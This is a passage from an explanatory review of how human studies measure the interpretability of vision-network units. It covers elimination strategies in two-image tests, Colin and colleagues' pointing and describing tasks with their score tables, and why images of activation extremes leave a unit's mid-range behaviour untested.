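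| Network | Participants | Accuracy in the control | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy in the 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% | 83% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% | 80% |

Elimination helps with both networks, but more with one than the other, so Colin and colleagues subtract each network's control score from its original score. This leaves 23 points for the ResNet and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their ranking.

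However, the reversal depends on correcting for guessing by subtraction. Another common correction divides the gain by the largest possible gain, which gives almost equal scores of 23/40 = 0.58 for the ResNet and 26.4/46.4 = 0.57 for the transformer. It is safer to conclude that a three-point difference between two networks in the standard test means very little.

The control also does not show that the standard test measures only elimination. Accuracy was much higher with the real references than with the uninformative ones. In the second experiment of Borowski and colleagues, people who saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones chose correctly in 65% or 73% of trials, so they must have learned something from that one image.

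Elimination is also arguably not always a mistake, because weakly activating images can show what suppresses a unit, which is part of its behaviour. But a score from the standard test mixes knowledge of what suppresses the unit with knowledge of what excites it, and researchers have usually presented the score as a measure of the latter.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. In the first, participants see a new photograph and click where they expect the pattern to be. In the second, they describe the pattern in a sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

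Both tasks use the same explanation, which consists of an image synthesised with MACO, nine top-activating photographs, and a heatmap of each photograph showing where the pattern is. Masking random parts of a photograph produces its heatmap.

The researchers studied directions found by sparse autoencoders instead of single units, to avoid polysemantic units. All six networks were vision transformers, so the results don't show how convolutional units would fare, although the tasks would work just as well with them.

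The program scores a click using the heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

- 0.5 · p/m if p is below m
- 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a point of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest point scores 1. Suppose the pattern occupies a small area, so that 80% of the pixels are below the average (m = 0.8). A click on a point with a higher value than 90% of the pixels then scores 0.75. If the heatmap is spread out and m = 0.5, the same click scores 0.9.

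Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level for every network, but this is only roughly right. Someone who clicks at random will score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, which is 0.5 for the spread-out heatmap and 0.35 for the concentrated one. People also don't click at random. They probably favour the main object, as they seem to have done in the occlusion test when they had no pictures to guide them. A group that clicked without seeing any explanation would show how much this habit affects the score.

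A model trained on images and text scores each written description for plausibility, meaning how well it fits the most important parts of the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions and images score about 0.19, and the highest scores are around 0.35. A second measure, agreement, compares the descriptions that different people wrote for the same pattern.

The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people. The table gives median scores for clicks (as percentages), plausibility and agreement, and average confidence. The first two networks learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large image collections without class labels and serve as a starting point for many tasks.

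| Network | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, a network of the same size trained with labels, on clicks and on both measures of the descriptions. Because these tasks are so different, the result is less likely to be an accident of one scoring rule. The heatmaps depend on the visualisation method used to make them, so the researchers also scored the clicks against heatmaps from another method. All the scores fell, ViT-B's from 86 to 74, but ViT-B still scored highest.

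People were most confident with DINOv2, but their clicks scored lowest on it. People can therefore feel that they understand a pattern and still not know where to find it. The same problem could affect every earlier experiment in which somebody named what they saw in a unit's pictures.

Patterns that occupied a small part of the image were easier to find and describe. Across the six networks, the correlation between how concentrated the patterns were and the click score was 0.91, but even a high correlation is only suggestive with so few networks.

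Six networks are too few to firmly support Colin and colleagues' further conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs. The correlations between interpretability and accuracy in classification and segmentation (outlining objects) ranged from −0.48 to −0.77. None was statistically significant, but a sample this small can't distinguish a moderate negative relationship from none.

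### What extreme images leave untested

In the standard test, both the references and the queries come from the ends of the unit's activation range. A good score shows that people can tell photographs near the top of the ranking from those near the bottom. People could score well and still be completely wrong about how the unit responds to the photographs in between, which are the majority.

For ResNet-50's snow-and-dog unit, for example, a participant would see nine snow scenes and correctly pick the query with snow every time, so the unit would count as easy to interpret even though the participant never learned that it also responds to dogs.

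The problem is not limited to badly chosen photographs. Consider two units that each read a single pixel x between 0 and 3. The first computes x, and the second computes

2x − 3·max(x − 1, 0) + 3·max(x − 2, 0),

which a small ReLU network can do.

| Pixel | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both units have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 3, with the same activations at those two values. Activation maximisation gives the same picture for both, and a participant would do equally well on both if the queries were close to 0 and 3. But the first unit responds more to a pixel of 2 than to a pixel of 1, and the second does the opposite, a difference that no picture of the extremes can show.

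Extremes are enough if we know that the unit is linear, like a first-layer unit before its ReLU. Among patches of a fixed norm, let M be the highest activation and L the lowest. A patch whose cosine similarity to the best patch is s then has an activation of exactly

(M + L)/2 + s·(M − L)/2.

With M = 5 and L = −3, the unit's response to a patch with a similarity of 0.5 is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The picture and these two numbers predict the unit's response to any such patch.

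*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) proves that synthesised images allow reliable predictions of a unit's activation only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. Predictions can still succeed for a particular trained network, and people's scores in the standard test show that they often do near the extremes of a unit's activation. To rely on predictions elsewhere, we would need to know more about the unit, such as that its activation rises steadily as an image comes to resemble the synthesised one.

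The same paper reports an experiment in which ordinary trained networks processed synthesised and natural images very differently on the way to a unit, even though both kinds of image excited it.

In the small network, the single edge (3, 3, 3, 0, 0) and the stripes (3, 0, 3, 0, 0) excite the top unit equally, but the edge gives pooled values of (0, 3, 0, 0) after the ReLU and the stripes give (3, 3, 3, 0). If photographs always showed a single edge and the search found the stripes, the picture would show a pattern that does excite the unit, but not the one that excites it in photographs.

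The paper also shows that someone can alter a network so that its visualisations mislead. For an unaltered network, a useful check that needs no participants is to run a unit's synthesised image and its top photographs through the network and compare their activations in each lower layer. If the synthesised image's activations differ from the photographs' activations much more than those differ from one another, the image is a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs, even if it looks clear.
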